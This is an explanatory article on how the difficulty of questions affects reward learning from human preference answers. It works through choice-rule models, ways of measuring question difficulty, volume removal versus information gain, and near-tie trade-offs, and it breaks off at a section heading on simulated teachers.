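# How the difficulty of questions affects reward learning from human answers

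## How a reward is learned from people's answers, and what makes a question hard

Reward learning is a family of methods for giving a machine a goal that nobody has managed to write down as a formula. A person, called the teacher, answers questions about examples of behaviour, and a program searches for a reward function (a rule that scores behaviour) whose scores fit the answers. Roboticists use these methods because a hand-written reward for even a simple household task tends to leave something out. Developers of language models use them in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where paid annotators compare pairs of responses and the developer trains the model to produce responses that the learned reward scores highly.

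A query is a single question, together with the examples shown and the answers allowed. In a comparison, a person picks the best of two or more examples, and in a rating, they grade just one. Answering queries takes people's time, so a learner can ask only a few. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022) treats about a hundred answers as a reasonable number to request from one person and thousands as infeasible. It also reports that people often struggle to answer the queries that learning programs choose. A person who struggles with a query may answer slowly, answer wrongly or skip it.

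### The learning loop

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a household robot that has to learn how fast its owner wants it to reach for the plates on the kitchen table. The possible speeds run from 0 to 10 metres per second, and the robot has no initial reason to favour any of them. It shows the owner two trajectories (recorded stretches of behaviour, usually video clips), one at 3 m/s and one at 7 m/s, and the owner picks the slower one. The robot then rates low speeds as more likely to be what the owner wants and high speeds as less likely, uses these revised estimates to choose a new pair, and asks again.

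Real tasks involve more than speed. Bıyık and colleagues, like many in robotics, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, R(ξ) = ω·Φ(ξ). Here Φ(ξ) lists measurable properties of the trajectory ξ, such as speed or distance from obstacles, and ω holds the weight that the teacher gives to each. Learning the reward then means learning ω. The program keeps a probability for every candidate ω and revises it by Bayes' rule after each answer:

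new probability of ω ∝ old probability of ω × probability that a teacher with weights ω would give this answer

### The choice rule

That last factor needs a model of how people choose. Early work assumed that teachers always pick the better option, as *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) recounts. Under that assumption a single slip of the finger rules out the true reward for good. The standard rule now allows for mistakes:

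P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R_A − R_B)))

Statisticians call this the logistic or Bradley-Terry model, and reward learning researchers often call a teacher who follows it Boltzmann-rational. R_A and R_B are the rewards of the two options by the teacher's own standard. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the teacher picks the better option, and at β = 0 the teacher guesses at random. The probability of picking the better option depends only on the product of β and the reward gap. It is 50% when the product is 0, 73% at 1, 88% at 2, and 98% at 4.

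Suppose the robot's trajectory loses one point of reward for each metre per second it is above or below the owner's preferred speed, and that β is 1. At the start, the preferred speed is equally likely to be 2, 5 or 8 m/s. An owner who prefers 2 m/s would choose the 3 m/s clip over the 7 m/s clip 98% of the time, one who prefers 5 m/s would choose it half the time, and one who prefers 8 m/s would choose it 2% of the time. If the owner chooses the 3 m/s clip, the probabilities of 2, 5 and 8 m/s change from a third each to about 65%, 33% and 1%. The probability of 8 m/s stays above zero because the owner might have made a mistake.

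Suppose the robot now asks about 4.9 and 5.1 m/s, the pair that Bıyık and colleagues give as the natural choice for a program that wants to cut the range of speeds in half. A perfect teacher's answer would eliminate half the candidates. But the rewards of the two clips differ by at most 0.2, so even a real owner who firmly prefers 2 m/s picks the slower clip only 55% of the time, which is close to a coin toss.

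Nobody observes β directly. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the usual model sets it to 1, and estimating it properly requires a calibration task whose reward the researcher already knows. Choices alone can't determine β because doubling it and halving every reward leaves each predicted choice unchanged. The survey also describes a cruder allowance for error, which Christiano and colleagues used in 2017. They assumed that a teacher follows the choice rule 90% of the time and answers at random otherwise, so even an enormous reward gap yields the right answer only 95% of the time. Another variant, in Bıyık's doctoral thesis, *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), replaces the logistic curve with the cumulative normal curve, which behaves much the same way.

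In simulations, *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that overestimating β hurt the learned reward more than underestimating it. If a teacher picks an option that is 2 points worse than the alternative, the rule gives that mistake a 12% chance when β is 1, but only about 0.03% when β is 4. With the higher β, the program will distort the reward considerably before it treats the choice as a mistake.

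### What makes a query hard

The 4.9 and 5.1 m/s clips are a near-tie, meaning two options that are almost equally good by the teacher's own standard. Most of the theory is about near-ties, partly because the choice rule describes them neatly, but people also find questions hard for other reasons.

A large difference between two options may still be hard to see. For example, one of two language-model responses may read fluently but contain a subtle error that would matter a great deal to an annotator who noticed it. In robotics, a bad camera angle can hide a large difference between two clips.

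A question can also be hard because it involves a trade-off. If one clip is slower but passes closer to the wine glasses, the owner can see both differences clearly and still has to weigh them. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) starts from the limits of working memory. Someone teaching a robot to carry a knife through a kitchen may attend to the hot stove and lose track of the people nearby. The paper's version of the choice rule gives each feature its own β, which is zero if the teacher chose as if the feature did not exist. Bıyık and colleagues suggest favouring questions in which one feature differs much more than any other, since people may find these easier to interpret. They tested this only on simulated teachers (programs that answer from a known reward function), so their results don't show whether people find such questions easier.

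Long or unfamiliar material raises cognitive load, the share of working memory that a task takes up. In an experiment in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), participants learned a rule for judging trajectories and then applied it in a domain new to them. Those who learned to judge by regret (roughly, how far behaviour falls short of the best available) agreed with their rule more than those who learned to judge by the reward collected, but reported more trouble focusing and following it. The paper attributes this trouble to the load of absorbing so much at once, which is plausible but remains a hypothesis.

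The answer format also affects how hard a question is. In *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021) count the answers each format allows. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down allows two, and so does a comparison of two clips. A ranking of four clips allows 24. A critique, in which the teacher may mark any set of moments in a clip, allows 1,024 if the clip has ten steps. These counts are only a rough guide to difficulty. Koppol and colleagues found a simple kind of critique the hardest format to use, as they had expected. But demonstrations, in which the teacher performs the task, were among the easiest, even though they allow the most answers.

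Formats also differ in what people can do when neither option seems better. The ten labelers in *PAWS* (2026), a paper on learning robot tasks from comparisons, saw two videos side by side and had to choose one. The users in *Few-Shot Preference Learning* could skip a question. Bıyık and colleagues modelled an "About Equal" button, using an extra parameter for the smallest difference a teacher can perceive. Without such a button, a near-tie still produces a label, which looks the same in the dataset as a firm preference.

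### What the choice rule leaves out

The choice rule directly represents only one of these sources of difficulty, near-ties, through the reward gap. The others must enter through β. *RLHF-Blender* (2023), which presents an interface for collecting several kinds of feedback, writes β as a weighted sum of terms for the type of feedback, the task, the stage of training and other factors. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) lets β vary from answer to answer according to how reliable each is likely to be. Common practice is still to use one fixed β for all answers.

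Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, explains that a comparison may be hard because the options are close or because the difference between them is hidden, and that both produce votes near 50–50. A program with a single fixed β infers a small reward gap in both cases, which can be wrong when the difference is hidden. More votes of the same kind do not help separate the two cases, because they determine only the product of β and the gap.

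In Xing's example, three items have true rewards A = 2, B = 1 and C = 0. People prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 88% of the time, so the majority is correct on every pair. But A's advantage over C is hard to notice, while B's is obvious. When the standard model is fitted to equal numbers of votes on each pair, it ranks B above A, because B's large margin over C outweighs A's small margin over B.

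Xing reanalysed a perceptual experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The steepness of each person's fitted choice curve, which corresponds to β, ranged from 0.45 to 2.70. At the smallest nonzero gap, people at those extremes would choose correctly about 61% and 94% of the time. The task has an objectively right answer and doesn't involve preferences, and the steepness combines the effects of eyesight, effort and attention. Even so, a sixfold spread on such a simple task makes it seem optimistic to assume a single β for a whole pool of annotators.

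### Measuring difficulty

Studies measure how hard questions are to answer through errors, time, self-report and performance on a second task. After every query, Bıyık and colleagues asked participants to rate how easy it was to choose on a seven-point scale, and to answer yes or no to whether they could tell the options apart. The second question helps identify queries in which the clips looked the same. Merker and colleagues used the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a standard workload questionnaire with six scales, including mental demand, physical demand and frustration. Their 12 participants filled it in once per condition, after 20 queries, so the scores can be used to compare methods but not to identify which individual queries were hard.

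Koppol and colleagues tried several measures at once on 144 online workers, who taught a program either to land a simulated spacecraft or to caption images. Participants rated their mental effort on a nine-point scale and their confidence on a four-point scale, and the researchers timed each answer. While answering, participants also had to press a key whenever a circle on the screen turned pink. A slow key press suggests that the main task takes up most of a person's working memory.

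Effort ratings and reaction times disagreed in the captioning task. People gave the highest effort ratings to queries that asked them to mark the part of an image that best justified its caption, yet they reacted to the pink circle fastest during those queries. Koppol and colleagues suspect that the longer answer times gave people more chances to attend to the circle. If so, the reaction-time measure is unreliable whenever formats differ much in how long they take to answer, as they usually do.

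Answer time is easy to log. In the tilted-bar data it fell from 2.2 seconds on exact ties to 1.4 seconds at the largest gap, as expected if near-ties are hard. But a long clip or a clumsy interface can also slow an answer, and a teacher who has stopped paying attention can answer quickly. For this reason, *Beyond Labels* (2026), which timed 101 annotators on selecting and ranking words, screened for inattentive people before modelling their times.

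### What counts as an error

An answer is an error only if it departs from some standard, and a preference doesn't come with one. If the owner says that 7 m/s is better, there is nothing to check that answer against. Researchers usually get around this problem in one of four ways.

Researchers can tell participants what to want. Merker and colleagues stated four objectives for a robot carrying coffee (keep the mug upright, stay near the table, stay away from the laptop and stay away from the person) and showed participants three trajectories that scored well under a fixed reward. This gives a clear standard, but it measures how well people apply someone else's preferences. Participants who would rather risk the laptop than tip the mug, and answer accordingly, are counted as wrong.

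A programmed reward is the usual standard for judging answers in simulated benchmarks, where every task comes with a scoring formula. *Few-Shot Preference Learning* compared its users' answers with that formula and sorted them into correct, incorrect and skipped. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) used the formula to generate the labels for its main experiments, marking the trajectory with the higher total reward as preferred. But the formula may reward something that viewers cannot see or do not care about, in which case the answers counted as errors include honest disagreement with the programmer.

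There is seldom a formula for which language-model response is better, so researchers often use the majority label among several annotators. That works if annotators share one standard and differ only by noise. *Subspace Inference* reports that its active method did badly on some tasks with crowd-sourced human labels, and suggests this was because the crowd held several distinct preferences. In that case, a minority view would be counted as a mistake.

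The remaining option is to ask the same teacher the same question twice. This allows for personal taste, but it measures consistency rather than accuracy. Under the choice rule, a teacher who picks the better option 73% of the time gives the same answer on two independent occasions only 61% of the time. Memory and fixed habits raise that figure, and someone who always favours the longer response will be consistent even when that response is worse. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports an experiment in which annotators did not notice that their recorded preferences had been swapped, which suggests that a person's earlier answer is an unreliable standard.

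### Measuring learning

Learning speed, or how fast the learned reward improves, also depends on what one measures. With simulated teachers the true weights are known, so Bıyık and colleagues report alignment, the cosine of the angle between the true and estimated weights, which is 1 when the two point the same way. Real people have no known true weights, so the researchers showed participants two trajectories, each optimised for the reward learned by a different method, and asked which fitted their preferences better.

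Merker and colleagues fixed the objectives in advance, so they could score the learned reward directly. After ten queries, they took the trajectories it ranked highest and checked how well these did on the fixed reward. Others train an agent on the learned reward and measure its behaviour. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) did this with ratings from eight people, and the agents did slightly worse than those trained on simulated ratings. Measuring an agent's behaviour comes closest to what a user would care about, but the result also depends on how good the training algorithm is.

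When learning is plotted on a graph, the choice between queries and time for the horizontal axis matters as much as the measure of learning on the vertical one. *Tell me why* (2024) has teachers choose between trajectories and also mark the better and worse parts of each. The paper acknowledges that this takes more mental effort per query but argues that the learner needs less interaction in total. However, all the answers came from a simulated teacher, so the experiments could not show how the extra effort affects people. If marking doubled the time per query from 10 to 20 seconds and cut the number of queries from 20 to 15, the teacher would answer fewer queries but spend 300 seconds instead of 200. Computing time also matters when a teacher has to wait for the next query. Bıyık's thesis plots learning against elapsed time and finds that selecting every query afresh can be slow enough to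 make choosing them in batches preferable.

The difficulty of questions and the speed of learning can vary independently. Once the robot has good evidence that its owner likes about 3 m/s, it could ask for a choice between 3 and 9 m/s. The owner would answer immediately and almost certainly correctly, but the robot would learn almost nothing. In Merker and colleagues' study, changing the program's starting assumptions altered the queries it chose and clearly improved the learned reward, while reported workload did not change. Information gain, the expected fall in the learner's uncertainty after one answer, is meant to balance how reliable an answer will be against how much the learner could learn from it. Whether that works with people depends on whether teachers answer easier queries more reliably, and whether a learner that asks easier queries reaches a good reward sooner. These two questions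 need separate evidence.

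## Which questions teach most, in theory, when people make mistakes

A learner that can ask only a few questions needs a rule for choosing them. It usually scores every possible query by how much one answer would teach on average, then asks the highest-scoring one. Planning a whole sequence of questions would be better, but Bıyık and colleagues point out that this is NP-hard (no known method solves such problems quickly), so programs plan one question at a time. Two such scores, volume removal and information gain, differ greatly in how they account for a teacher's mistakes.

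### Volume removal

Volume removal, the older score, ranks questions by how many candidate rewards they discard. If the teacher never errs, each answer rules out the candidates that disagree with it, and the best question rules out half of them whichever answer the teacher gives.

If the teacher can make mistakes, the program applies Bayes' rule as before, multiplying each candidate's probability by that of the answer. Until it rescales the results, they add up to less than 1, and volume removal counts the shortfall as the volume removed. Let p be the probability, averaged over all candidates, that the teacher picks A. Answer A then leaves a total of p and removes 1 − p, while answer B removes p. On average:

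expected volume removed = p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

The score is highest, at one half, when p = 50%. It depends only on how evenly the answers split overall. The split can be even because half the candidates predict A and half predict B, all with near certainty, or because every candidate gives A and B equal probability.

If a query shows two identical clips, every candidate reward function gives each clip a 50% chance of being chosen. Bıyık and colleagues prove that such a query is a global optimum of volume removal, because with K options the score cannot exceed 1 − 1/K, and K identical clips reach that limit. (One line of their proof squares each candidate's probabilities before averaging, whereas their program averages first, but identical clips reach the limit either way.) Yet the answer teaches nothing, because it shrinks every candidate's probability by the same factor, and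 rescaling restores the probabilities that the program started with.

The same flaw explains the choice between 4.9 and 5.1 m/s. If the robot considers every preferred speed from 0 to 10 m/s equally likely, the answers to that question split evenly, so it scores one half. Choices between 3 and 7 m/s and between 5 m/s and 5 m/s also score one half, so the score does not distinguish the useful question from the useless ones. Bıyık and colleagues suggest that volume removal worked well in earlier systems only because the optimisers missed the true optimum and returned other queries, some of them more informative.

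### Information gain

Information gain measures the learner's progress directly, as the expected fall in its uncertainty about the reward. The unit is the bit. For an event with probability p, the uncertainty (or entropy) is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which is 1 bit for a fair coin toss, 0 for a certainty and 0.84 bits for a 73–27 split.

The definition can be turned into something easier to compute. The combined uncertainty about the reward ω and the answer is the same whichever of the two the learner finds out first:

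H(ω) + H(answer, given ω) = H(answer) + H(ω, given the answer)

Moving terms across gives

information gain = H(ω) − H(ω, given the answer) = H(answer) − H(answer, given ω)

The first term on the right is the learner's uncertainty about what the teacher will answer. The second is the teacher's own uncertainty, averaged over the candidate rewards, which would remain even if the learner already knew the reward. The program estimates both terms by sampling candidate rewards and working out how a teacher with each one would answer. Bıyık and colleagues used 100 candidates at a time, and the amount of computation is of the same order as for volume removal.

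Suppose only two candidate rewards remain, and they are equally likely.

| Query | Learner's uncertainty (bits) | Teacher's uncertainty (bits) | Information gain (bits) | Volume removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The options tie under both candidates | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| The candidates clearly disagree about which option is better | 1 | about 0 | about 1 | 0.5 |
| The candidates clearly agree about which option is better | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |

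The last query is as easy for the teacher as the second but teaches nothing, like the earlier choice between 3 and 9 m/s.

Between the extremes, the gain depends on how reliably the teacher answers. If the two candidates favour different options by the same margin, one answer provides 0.16 bits when the teacher picks the better option 73% of the time, 0.47 bits at 88% and 0.87 bits at 98%. When β is 1, the choice rule gives these accuracies for reward gaps of 1, 2 and 4, so doubling the gap from 1 to 2 roughly triples the information gained from an answer.

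For the household robot with three equally likely preferred speeds of 2, 5 and 8 m/s, the choice between 3 and 7 m/s gives 0.58 bits of information and the choice between 4.9 and 5.1 m/s gives 0.005. Volume removal scores the two questions equally, although the first gives about 120 times as much information.

Bıyık and colleagues stress that they did not add a bonus for easy questions. The preference for them comes entirely from the second term, which depends on the choice rule, so information gain avoids only the kind of difficulty that the choice rule describes. If a bad camera angle hides a large difference between two clips, the program still computes a large reward gap, predicts a confident answer and may well ask the question.

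Choosing one question at a time also has a theoretical weakness. The 2019 paper contained a proof that this approach comes close to the best possible sequence, but Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) no longer make that claim in their longer journal article, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, and state that information gain has no such guarantee. The guarantee would require a question's value to fall after every earlier answer, but a surprising answer can raise it. Suppose the learner is 95% sure of one of two candidates, and the teacher answers a question that separates them with 98% reliability. That question would provide 0.22 bits. If the answer contradicts the favoured candidate, the learner's confidence in it drops to 26%, and a second question of the same kind would provide 0.71 bits. Volume removal does have a guarantee, but it applies to the volume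 before rescaling, so Bıyık, Losey and colleagues conclude that it tells us little about learning.

### Letting the teacher answer "about equal"

A designer can also change the answers on offer. In their model of the "about equal" button, Bıyık and colleagues write δ for the smallest perceptible difference. With β set to 1, the probabilities become

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + R_B − R_A))

P(B) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + R_A − R_B))

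P(about equal) = (exp(2δ) − 1) × P(A) × P(B)

At δ = 0, the teacher never gives the third answer, "about equal", and the ordinary choice rule applies. At δ = 1, the value in the paper's simulations, a teacher who sees two equally good clips answers "about equal" 46% of the time and picks each clip 27% of the time. When clip A is better by 4 points, the teacher picks A 95% of the time, answers "about equal" 4% and picks B less than 1%.

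The "about equal" answer spares people a forced guess and also makes the question more informative. Suppose one candidate reward makes two clips equally good and another makes clip A better by 4 points. A forced choice between the clips gives only 0.26 bits of information, because a teacher who picks A might be guessing. Adding the third answer, with δ = 1, raises this to 0.41 bits, because "about equal" is strong evidence for the first candidate and choosing A becomes stronger evidence for the second.

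Bıyık and colleagues also write that the third answer, "about equal", stops identical clips from maximizing volume removal. That is true at δ = 1 but not in general. With three answers, volume removal is highest when each is equally likely. For any δ up to ln 2 (about 0.69), teachers answer "about equal" at most a third of the time, and most often when the clips are identical. Identical clips therefore come closest to an even split and still get the top score. Their information gain is zero at every δ.

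People differ in how small a difference they notice, so a fixed δ may fit some teachers badly. The paper's appendix shows how to learn δ along with the reward. The exact calculation is slow because the program needs a fresh sample of rewards for every value of δ. A faster version treats δ as one more unknown to learn, but it uses some questions to learn δ that could have gone to the reward.

### Charging for questions and knowing when to stop

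A learner that considers only information gain never has a reason to stop asking, since almost any question teaches a little. Bıyık and colleagues therefore subtract a cost c(Q) from the information gain of each question Q. The cost can stand for the time a question takes, how many similar ones the teacher has already seen or how hard it is to interpret, and a designer could also set different costs for different answer formats. The learner asks the question with the highest net value and stops when that value is negative. For example, if c(Q) is 0.1 bits for every question, the learner would still ask a question that gains 0.16 bits, but not the choice between 4.9 and 5.1 m/s, which gains less than 0.1.

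The paper offers a proof that this stopping rule is optimal, and the journal article restates the theorem. The proof relies on diminishing returns: if no single question is worth its cost now, no list of questions is worth its total cost. This holds for a list fixed in advance, but it can fail if the learner chooses the second question based on the first answer.

Suppose an owner cares only about the robot's speed or only about the height of its arm, and the four possible preferences (fast, slow, high and low) are equally likely. If the robot asks which feature matters, the owner answers correctly 88% of the time, so the question teaches 0.47 bits on average. The robot could instead ask which speed or which height the owner prefers. An owner who cares about that feature answers correctly 98% of the time, but one who doesn't answers at random, so asking this first teaches only 0.44 bits. If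 a question must teach more than 0.55 bits to be worth asking, neither qualifies on its own, and the rule tells the robot to stop. But once the robot knows which feature probably matters, a question about that feature teaches 0.77 bits. The two questions together would teach 1.24 bits, more than the 1.10 needed to justify asking both. The rule is a sensible approximation, but it will sometimes stop too early.

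Costs can also steer the learner towards pairs of clips that differ mainly in one feature. For this purpose Bıyık and colleagues set

c(Q) = ε − (largest feature difference) + (second-largest feature difference)

where ε is a constant. If two clips differ by 2.0 in speed and 0.3 in height, the cost is ε − 1.7. If they differ by 2.0 in speed and 1.8 in height, it is ε − 0.2. The second pair costs 1.5 bits more than the first, which is more than any answer to a two-option question can teach. The penalty can easily outweigh the information, then, and its size depends on how the designer scaled the features. The paper measures each feature in standard deviations and in effect trades one standard deviation for one bit, without evidence from people that this is the right rate.

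Weighing a question's information against a teacher's time or effort requires converting that time or effort into bits. Bıyık and colleagues used simulation to set ε. For each of 100 simulated teachers, they found the first query at which learning had levelled off, meaning the alignment between the true and learned weights had stayed within a band of 0.02 for three queries in a row. They calculated the ε that would have made the net value zero at that query, then used the average across teachers on 100 other simulated teachers. The resulting ε is based on when further questions stop helping a typical simulated learner, so it would be the same whether a question took a real teacher five seconds or five minutes.

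Subtracting a penalty for the teacher's time from a question's information may be the wrong calculation for a session of fixed length, even if the penalty is well chosen. Suppose one question is worth 0.47 bits and takes 10 seconds, another is worth 0.87 bits and takes 30 seconds, and the penalty is 0.3 bits per minute. The net values are 0.42 and 0.72 bits, so the learner asks the slower question. But the quicker question yields 2.8 bits per minute and the slower one 1.7. If the teacher has agreed to ten minutes and similar questions remain available, the learner should rank questions by bits per minute.

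### The case for hard questions

The conclusion of Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, seems to contradict the results above. They study a learner that asks no questions and only watches someone make yes-or-no decisions. Their running example is an emergency doctor who decides whether to treat patients for a heart attack. Treating a healthy patient and failing to treat a sick one are both mistakes, and the learner has to infer how the doctor weighs one against the other.

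Laidlaw and Russell show that a single threshold t, between 0 and 1, captures this trade-off. A doctor who minimises expected harm treats every patient whose probability of a heart attack is at least t. A doctor who treats at 30% and sends a patient home at 20% must have a threshold between 20% and 30%. A doctor who treats at 99% and sends patients home at 1% could have almost any threshold.

To find t to within a margin e, with at most a probability α of failure, it is enough to observe

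ln(2/α) / (d × e) decisions

where d is the density of cases around the threshold. If the patients' probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, so that d = 1, then 74 decisions are enough to find t to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. If cases near the threshold are a tenth as common, the number rises to 738. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. They also prove that if every case is clear-cut, with a probability of exactly 0 or 1, no number of decisions will reveal the threshold.

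At the threshold, the doctor expects treating and not treating to be equally bad, so choosing between them is a near-tie. According to the theorem, learning the preference exactly requires near-ties.

The result depends on strong assumptions. The observer must know how likely a heart attack is for every patient, given what the doctor can see. The doctor must apply the threshold without random errors, and there must be only one number to learn. Laidlaw and Russell allow one kind of imperfect doctor, who uses only some of the data, such as blood pressure and heart rate. If the observer knows which data the doctor uses, the number of decisions needed is the same. If not, the threshold can still be identified under some further conditions, but their bound on the number of decisions grows with 1/e² instead of 1/e.

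In an appendix, they discuss Bıyık and colleagues' paper and a similar one by Mindermann and colleagues, and deny that there is a conflict. They write that decisions near the boundary are probably the hardest for people, but that an observer has to see them to recover the preferences exactly. On this view, there is a trade-off between how easy the problem is for the person and how much the observer can identify.

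### Whether the two results fit together

Laidlaw and Russell describe the easy-question methods as favouring queries that minimise the person's uncertainty, which leaves out the other half of information gain. But their analysis and information gain agree completely about obvious questions. In one of their examples, nobody would quarantine a traveller with a perfectly accurate negative test, so observing that decision reveals nothing about a person's preferences. Information gain also gives it zero bits, as in the last row of the table above.

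Near-ties are also necessary in comparisons when the teacher never errs. Suppose the robot shows its owner one clip below the preferred speed and one above it. The owner picks whichever is closer, so the robot learns only whether the preferred speed is below the midpoint. To find that speed to within 0.1 m/s, the robot must at some point show two clips whose midpoint is within 0.1 m/s of it. The rewards of those clips differ by at most 0.2 points, however far apart their speeds are.

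When people make random errors, the robot no longer strictly needs hard questions to learn an exact preference. Suppose the owner follows the choice rule with a known β of 1, and the robot repeatedly shows the clips at 3 and 7 m/s. An owner who picks the slower clip 88% of the time must find it 2 points better, which implies a preferred speed of 4 m/s. The robot would learn the exact speed from the rate of mistakes on a fairly clear question. But this works only if people's mistakes follow the formula exactly and each answer is independent of the last. Someone who sees the same two clips fifty times will probably repeat their first answer.

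Near-ties are still an efficient way to measure the exact size of a reward gap. Under the choice rule, the information one answer gives about that size (the Fisher information) is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of picking the better option. This product is 0.25 at a tie and 0.018 at a gap of 4 points, about 14 times less.

The robot also runs out of easy questions as it learns. While it is deciding between preferred speeds of 2 and 8 m/s, one answer to the choice between 3 and 7 m/s makes it 98% confident. Once it has only 2.9 and 3.1 m/s left to decide between, even the best pair of clips differs by only 0.2 points, with each speed favoring a different clip. An answer is then right 55% of the time and provides 0.007 bits, so the robot would need about 135 answers on average to become 95% confident. A robot that maximizes information gain would choose near-ties at this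 stage because nothing better remains, but one that sensibly weighed information against the effort of answering would have stopped long before.

A near-tie is worth asking about only if the remaining candidates predict different winners. For an owner who likes about 3 m/s, the clips at 4.9 and 5.1 m/s are nearly equal because they are nearly the same clip. Every candidate below 4.9 m/s predicts the same 55% preference for the slower one, so the answer can't separate them. Clips at 1 and 5 m/s are also nearly equal for this owner, but they look quite different, and a small change in the preferred speed changes the predicted answer. The owner may find it hard to weigh "too slow" against "too fast". Laidlaw and Russell's argument supports asking this kind of difficult question.

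Their reconciliation therefore holds for a careful teacher and an observer who wants precision. But they also show that if the doctor is only close to optimal, the observer may never learn the threshold. Decisions near the threshold reveal a preference only if people make them carefully, and these are the decisions where carelessness does the least harm. For example, two doctors whose true thresholds are 45% and 55% might both treat everyone above 45%. The second doctor is making mistakes, but they do little harm by either doctor's standards, because treating and not treating the patients between 45% and 55% are almost equally good.

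The value of asking the hardest questions depends on how the learned preference will be used. A robot that moves at 3.1 m/s for an owner who prefers 3.0 loses only a tenth of a point, so it has little reason to ask them. Laidlaw and Russell also want to check whether a doctor applies the same threshold to patients with and without insurance. Here the goal is to learn the threshold itself, and even a small difference between the two groups could be important.

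Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, defend asking about near-ties for language models on similar grounds, and their teachers do make random errors. The learner is given a fixed set of response pairs and must learn to predict the better response in every pair. For each pair it keeps a range of plausible reward gaps, and it needs more labels if that range includes zero. If the whole range lies above zero, the better response is already clear, and more labels would only refine the size of the gap. Their simpler algorithm always picks the pair whose range would have to shrink the most to exclude zero, which favours pairs whose gaps are uncertain and estimated to be small.

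Zhao and Jun's method can need far fewer labels than a standard method that tries to reduce uncertainty equally everywhere. They consider n unrelated pairs, all with a gap of 1 except for one with a small gap g. Leaving aside constants and logarithms, the standard method needs a number of labels that grows as n/g², while theirs needs n + 1/g². With 100 pairs and g = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels against 200. Their method needs fewer because it labels the easy pairs less thoroughly than the hard one. The hard pair still needs many labels, and that number grows without limit as the gap shrinks.

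This result depends on requiring the reward model to rank every pair correctly. Zhao and Jun defend this requirement by arguing that a reward model should capture fine distinctions as well as identify the best response. They leave open how the reward model's accuracy affects the language model trained on it. If confusing two almost equally good responses does little harm to the trained model, a developer could make better use of the labels on other pairs.

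### When noise depends on more than the reward gap

All these calculations except Laidlaw and Russell's use the standard choice rule, in which a larger reward gap always makes a question easier. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, change that assumption. In their model each person has an ideal point, like the owner's preferred speed, and likes options less the further they are from it. People judge these distances imperfectly, and the error grows in proportion to the squared distance. If D_A and D_B are the squared distances of the two options from the ideal, then

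P(A preferred) = Φ( (D_B − D_A) / (σ √(D_A² + D_B²)) )

where σ sets the overall amount of noise and Φ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1, such as the logistic one.

Only the ratio of the two options' distances from the ideal matters in this formula, so options at distances of 1 and 2 are as easy to tell apart as options at 10 and 20. The ratio is near 1, and the answer nearly random, when the two options are almost the same or when they lie extremely far from the ideal in opposite directions. The teacher answers most reliably when one option is exactly at the ideal, but still sometimes errs.

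The two rules can rank the same questions differently. For an owner who prefers 2 m/s, choosing between 0 and 10 m/s is easier than choosing between 3 and 7 m/s under the standard rule, because the reward gap is 6 points instead of 4. Under Nadagouda and colleagues' rule, it is slightly harder. Their program therefore centers the two options on its current best guess of the ideal, separates them along the direction in which that guess is most uncertain, and then searches for a moderate distance between them. If the noise were constant, the program would place the options as far apart as possible.

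They justify the new rule by arguing that people lose any common ground for comparison when options are too dissimilar. This is plausible for two text summaries with nothing in common, but less so for two speeds. Experiments can test whether very different options make people less reliable, and the answer determines how far apart a learner should place its options.

Merker and colleagues make the noise depend on attention instead, by giving each feature its own β. Before each query, their robot sets these values by assuming which features the person will attend to, then selects the query with the highest information gain under them. If two clips differ only in features with a β of zero, the model gives both answers equal probability and the query has no information gain, however large the true difference in reward. This covers a kind of difficulty that the standard rule misses, but it also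 adds a new source of error. If the robot wrongly assumes that someone is watching the knife's distance from the stove, it will treat a guess as a considered answer.

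## Simulations with imperfect artificial teachers

Most tests of question-choosing methods use simulated teachers. Researchers write the true reward themselves, so they can count every wrong answer and measure how far the learned reward is from the true one. Simulated answers also take almost no time to produce. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* notes that earlier methods needed up to 50,000 of them to learn some robot-arm tasks. At ten seconds an answer, a person would need about 139 hours for a single run, and researchers usually repeat each experiment several times.

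### Information gain, volume removal and random questions

Bıyık and colleagues compared information gain with volume removal in four simulated settings: an abstract linear system, a car driving near another car, a robot that tosses an object into baskets, and a mobile robot arm that reaches for a goal among obstacles. They drew 100 reward functions at random and simulated a teacher for each. The program picked its questions from 500,000 pairs of trajectories prepared in advance.

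Selecting queries by information gain led to faster learning per query in all four settings, measured by the alignment between the true and estimated weights. This held whether or not the teacher could answer "about equal". It also held in the three settings where the researchers let the program design its own trajectories instead of choosing from the prepared set.

Letting simulated teachers answer "about equal" reduced the number of wrong answers and made learning faster. To find out why, Bıyık and colleagues reran the simulations and discarded those answers. Learning slowed in every setting except the linear system, where the change was very small. So part of the benefit comes from the information in the "about equal" answers, as the theory predicts. The option still helped when the smallest difference a teacher could perceive varied between teachers and the program had to learn it along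 with the reward.

Teachers gave far fewer wrong answers to questions chosen by information gain than to those chosen by volume removal, especially early on, but only slightly fewer than to random questions. Since random questions were nearly as easy to answer, any advantage information gain has over them must come mainly from asking about things the learner doesn't already know.

The size of that advantage is open to dispute. *Few-Shot Preference Learning* cites two earlier papers for the claim that active methods with simple reward models are not significantly more data-efficient than random sampling in practice. Volume removal is a weaker baseline than random sampling because it is known to favor near-ties.

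### Teachers with one fault each

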